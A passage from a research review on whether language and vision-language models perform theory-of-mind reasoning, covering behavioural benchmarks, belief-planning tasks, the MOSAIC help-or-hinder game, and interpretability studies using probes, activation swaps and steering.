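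Nickel and colleagues suggest that early details lose their influence as the written reasoning gets longer. The format may also contribute, because it has the model record what Esther believes after each sentence and has no obvious place for what she once told her parents. Both explanations rest on few answers, since each model answered at most 14 of these questions per alteration. A 12-point change in the average can therefore come from fewer than a dozen answers across all six models.

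The written beliefs and the final answers tended to be right or wrong together, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models mostly relied on what they had written. A difficult story could also have caused both errors without one leading to the other.

### Human-like answers or human-like computation?

Researchers who disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind often mean different things by it, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman. It can mean that a model infers the same mental states from an action as people do, or that it infers them by the same process. Favourable studies mostly compare models' answers with people's, while critical ones mostly alter the stories to find out whether the process differs, so both can be right.

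They prefer tests of how a model reaches its answers, and compare a model that only matches answers to a robot programmed to pass the mirror test. In that test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not make the test useless for animals.

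Their other reason is that a company can add each published failure to a model's training data, and the model then passes those items without reasoning any better. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this "training away". They recommend testing open models that stay fixed, and using tests that apply a familiar principle to a new kind of situation. Ullman had already declined to supply a systematic set of alterations in 2023, because developers could train models on it.

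They also warn against reading too much into failures. Altered stories often require other abilities, such as knowledge of materials or keeping track of more people, and each needs its own control. Written stories also contain hints that a live scene would not. If a story mentions that Sam can't taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included that detail and decide that Sam must be relying on the label.

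It is hard to require a model to compute as people do, because psychologists disagree about what people compute. Hu, Sosa and Ullman mention several proposals, including that people may apply a theory of how minds produce actions, simulate the other person's decision with their own minds, or go directly from visible cues to mental states. A model could differ from all of these and still track perception reliably, just as a pocket calculator multiplies correctly in binary although few people do mental arithmetic that way.

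For the two-step problem, we only need to know whether a model's answers about an agent's beliefs depend on what the agent perceived, including in situations unlike those the model was trained on. Minimal pairs can test this without settling whether the model resembles a person. But they test it only for the situations they include, so Hu, Sosa and Ullman are right that passing more items is not by itself much reassurance.

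### Producing a belief instead of reporting one

A model asked where Sally will look can infer from the question that her belief matters. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) removed the question and instead gave models the task of making characters hold certain beliefs. A model could move objects and send characters from room to room, but could not persuade them by talking. To make Sally believe that her marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, the model might bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out and then move the marble to the box. To succeed, the model has to control who sees what, even though nobody asks it about this.

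The researchers set 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some combined two or three simpler goals. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. The 40 people in that group used a click-and-drag version and had first passed two easy tasks.

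Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a story with questions. The table compares the two formats for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-5 but was less than half as good at causing the beliefs. Ranking the two models by their scores on ordinary belief questions would therefore have put them in the wrong order for this task.

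GPT-5 also succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may be better at tasks that suit its training as an agent. The tasks may also have been easier than the questions, because a planner can choose a simple sequence of events, while a reader has to follow the sequence in the story.

Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the planning task does not rule out shortcuts. A fixed recipe (show a character the object, send her out, move it) would achieve the simplest false-belief goals. It would work less well for combined goals, where an action that produces one belief can undo another, and GPT-5 still achieved 60 to 70 per cent of the goals that combined three or more. The characters also always obey, and the goals state which beliefs to produce, so GPT-5 had to work out what each character should see but did not have to recognise that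 beliefs mattered.

Slater and colleagues take GPT-5's greater sensitivity to the setting as a sign that models may rely on associations between words. On false-belief goals, the standard deviation of its success rate across settings was about 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for people. With 88 such tasks per setting, chance could account for much of that variation. The difference was larger on true-belief goals, where the standard deviation was about 10 points for GPT-5 and 4 for people.

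### MOSAIC: sending signals and reading them

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a game in which models must influence another character through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Two characters share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. The informed character knows which box has the money, and the seeker has to find out. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the seeker opens.

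The informed character must either help or hinder the seeker, and its instructions tell it either to consider what the seeker believes or to act only on its own preferences. When hindering, a character that ignores the seeker's beliefs should walk towards the money and reveal where it is, while one that considers them should lead the seeker to the empty box. The main score is the share of trials that end as expected. A seeker that always goes to the same box can get half of them right by luck, so Yan and colleagues also report how often each model picked the box it chose most.

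The study tested 11 vision-language models. Telling the informed character to consider the seeker's beliefs made no reliable difference, and most models could not produce movements and glances that pointed consistently to a box. InternVL3.5-14B could when it was helping, but the seeker's choices were almost unrelated to its signals. No vision-language model both sent clear signals and followed them.

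PCM-LLM, an earlier program by Yan and colleagues with a built-in component for representing other agents' beliefs, got the expected results in every condition. But its informed character moved and looked mostly towards the money even when it was supposed to deceive the seeker, and the seeker tended to go the other way. False movements and glances therefore can't have misled the seeker, which may instead have believed a spoken lie or distrusted a rival.

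The paper's title suggests that the models judged beliefs correctly and then failed to act on them. The paper's scores measure only signals and outcomes, so they cannot distinguish a model that misjudged the seeker's beliefs from one that judged them correctly but could not steer its character. The paired questions in the planning task separate these cases better. Yan and colleagues also tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters and had no human comparison group.

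One of their controls would be useful in other visual tests. They replaced the picture of the room with a blank image for two of the models, and the outcomes hardly changed. These models also received a written description of where things were, so they could play without using the picture.

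## Do models compute perception before belief internally?

Some language models use a stated fact about who can see whom when they work out what a character believes. But nobody has yet found an earlier step inside a model in which it works out who saw what from a story that doesn't say so. The evidence comes from studies that read or alter a model's internal numbers while it processes a story, which outside researchers can do only with openly available models.

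### Probes, swaps and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then predicts the next token from the last token's activations. Researchers have three main tools for finding out what these numbers do.

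A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether Sally saw the marble move. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

In a *swap*, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it changes as predicted, something in those activations affects the answer. But the activations may contain more than the fact of interest. Researchers also often search for the part of the activations that has the effect they want, and this search can find a part that changes the answer in a swap but plays no role in ordinary use.

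*Steering* means adding the same vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations on every question. If this changes the answers more than a random vector does, the vector's direction can influence the output, but this is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

### What probes could read in 2024

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied probes and steering to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They used BigToM stories, including the one about Noor and the milk pitcher. Each version of that story specifies whether she sees her coworker swap the milk, and is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained two probes on the output of a single attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would think it was.

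In Mistral, probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads detected nothing about Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

Steering along the direction that the probes used to read Noor's view had almost no effect. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions went from 33 to 30 per cent. Steering along a different direction, which picked out false statements that Noor would accept, raised false-belief accuracy to 66 per cent but lowered true-belief accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. Random vectors barely changed either.

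Mistral improved with steering, answering both versions correctly for 58 per cent of stories, up from 31. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy also rose, from 47 to 74 per cent, but its share of correct pairs rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering had mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken.

The effective directions were sensitive to the words indicating whether Noor saw the swap, among others, so information about perception reaches them. But Zhu and colleagues trained the probes to detect beliefs, not perceptions, so their results can't show whether the model has a separate step that represents what Noor saw.

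### How Llama-3 keeps track of two drinks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for belief tracking and tests its parts with swaps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its CausalToM stories, two characters each do something to an object. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise. Llama-3 answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly when the story didn't mention who could observe whom, and 92 per cent when it did.

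On their account, the model does the following:

1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
2. At the word "beer", it stores the markers of the character and object that belong with it.
3. When the question asks about Bob and the bottle, it copies their markers to the end of the prompt and finds the drink stored with matching ones. This gives only another marker, "first drink".
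4. In later layers, it uses that marker to fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps *lookbacks*, because the end of the prompt retrieves something stored at an earlier word.

One swap shows the difference between the last two steps. Suppose the question about the original story is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the final token, the colon after "Answer", from the second story's run into the original story's run.

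When the researchers copied activations from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the activations contained the word itself. When they copied from a layer between 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original story. The copied activations seem to have contained only "first drink", and the model then looked up which drink that was in the story it was reading.

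### When Bob can observe Carla

Another version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. This changes the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee". To trace the effect, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which he can't.

| Activations copied | Layers where the answer changes from "unknown" to the drink |
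|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the start of the answer | after 31 |
| Both | after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set alone fails, but copying both works. Prakash and colleagues infer that another lookback happens in these layers, in which the model puts a marker on the observation sentences and a matching one on the later tokens. Replacing only one of the two leaves a mismatch. They suspect, with less certainty, that the lookback retrieves Carla's order marker, which would lead the model to the drink she poured.

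This amounts to a perception step only in a limited sense. The model processes the fact about observation before it retrieves the drink, but that order proves little, since anything that determines an answer has to come before it. The stronger evidence is that the researchers could change Bob's belief by changing what he could see, without changing the drinks.

However, the story states that Bob can observe Carla, so the model never has to infer this from where he is standing or which way he is facing. This is close to a given-access condition, and the lookback belongs mostly to the second step, inferring a belief from known access.

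The same pattern appeared in preliminary tests on BigToM, where the stories are more varied but also state whether the character saw the change. The information was in different parts of the activations, so the model doesn't seem to store it in one fixed place. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models Prakash and colleagues studied could reliably answer questions that depended on who could observe whom. The swaps also used only questions the model had answered correctly, so they help explain its successes but not its errors.

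### Replications in 2026

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in about 99 per cent of cases. When the story stated what someone believed, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged at least 95 per cent of the time.

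Because that experiment edits the story rather than the activations, it shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but not where in the model this happens. Steele and colleagues say they have not located it, but they did find what comes afterwards. One part of the activations holds a colour, whether believed or real. Another part, at the end of the question, selects which of the two the model reports. Swapping this selector switched the answer between belief and reality every time.

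They then removed the selector from ordinary runs, without any swapping, to test whether it still mattered. OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is much better evidence that a model normally uses a part than a successful swap or a higher score after steering.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the relevant attention heads are specific to reasoning about minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. They also wrote short Python programs in which a variable either keeps an old copy of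 a list or follows later changes to it.

In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, influenced whether the model gave the old value or the current one. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The first group was much the same in all three tasks. Its heads' effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and 0.87 with those in the programs. A steering vector derived from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from beliefs.

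These heads seem to detect that a record is out of date, whether the record is a belief, a photograph or a variable. This is useful for the Sally-Anne test, but an earlier step must still determine that Alice did not see the move. Sahin and colleagues did not look for that step. They also used only three story templates and did not test the same heads on stories with more varied events.

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, in which Prakash and colleagues found the same lookbacks, is Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies similar methods to higher-order beliefs in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which are newer but smaller. Size may matter, since the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models. Models that reason in writing may also use that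 writing to work out who saw what, and a study of the activations just before a one-word answer would miss this.

### Steering vision-language models

Li and colleagues used their grid-world scenes, GridToM, to train probes on two vision-language models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. From the middle layers onwards, many attention heads distinguished correct from incorrect accounts of what the main agent would believe. The researchers then steered the most informative heads towards the agent's perspective. The table gives percentage accuracy on first-order beliefs when the models received both video and text.

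| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

Before steering, LLaVA was right about exactly one of the two versions in nearly every pair, probably because it gave the same answer to both. Steering broke that pattern and raised the share of pairs with both versions right from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

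The Qwen2-VL figures can't all be correct. A model that gets 60.4 per cent of the true-belief versions and 97.4 per cent of the false-belief versions right must get both right in at least 57.8 per cent of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2 per cent. The true-belief gain may be real, but the size of the overall improvement is unclear.

Even a clear gain would not show whether the model had improved at taking the right perspective or at drawing the right conclusion from it. Li and colleagues' labels combine the two steps, so the steering vector does too.

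VisionToM, the method in *Video-Only ToM*, uses a visual vector and a reasoning vector. The visual vector comes from comparing a model's activations on ordinary video with its activations on video subtly altered to make it answer wrongly. The reasoning vector comes from comparing right and wrong answers to questions about the same video. The table shows percentage accuracy on the belief questions in EgoToM, the benchmark filmed with head-mounted cameras.

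| Model | No steering | Visual vector only | Reasoning vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6 | 45.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 |

Random vectors changed these scores by less than half a point, and reversing the vectors lowered them by 8 to 18 points. The visual vector alone barely improved scores on questions about beliefs, although it raised LLaVA's score on questions about goals from 61.5 to 73.2 per cent. In the largest model, it added nine points when combined with the reasoning vector, so better visual processing may help only if the model can use the visual information.

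The visual vector affects what the model itself extracts from the video, not its judgement of what the camera wearer noticed. The reasoning vector may capture anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, including their wording. The two vectors therefore should not be equated with the two steps of perspective-taking. When the vectors learned on EgoToM were applied unchanged to video from MMToM-QA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on beliefs rose from 47.0 to 64.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This is some evidence that the reasoning vector captures more than wording. But strong enough steering makes the models produce garbled or endlessly repeated text, which shows that the method pushes them away from their normal operation.

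### The experiment still to do

A direct test would need stories in which the model has to infer whether Sally saw Anne move the marble. Sally might leave the room, close her eyes or stand behind a door during the move. Researchers would look for activations that represent "Sally did not see the move" in all of these stories and swap them with activations from stories in which she did see it. The model's answers about where Sally thinks the marble is should then change, while its answers about where the marble really is should stay the same. Removing those activations from ordinary runs, as Steele and colleagues did with their selector, would show whether the model normally relies on them.

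The same swap could also help explain failures, though none of the swap studies described here has tried this. If a model wrongly predicts that Sally will look in the box, researchers could replace its representation of what she saw with the correct one. This would apply the given-access condition to the activations, and the new answer would help researchers identify which step had failed.
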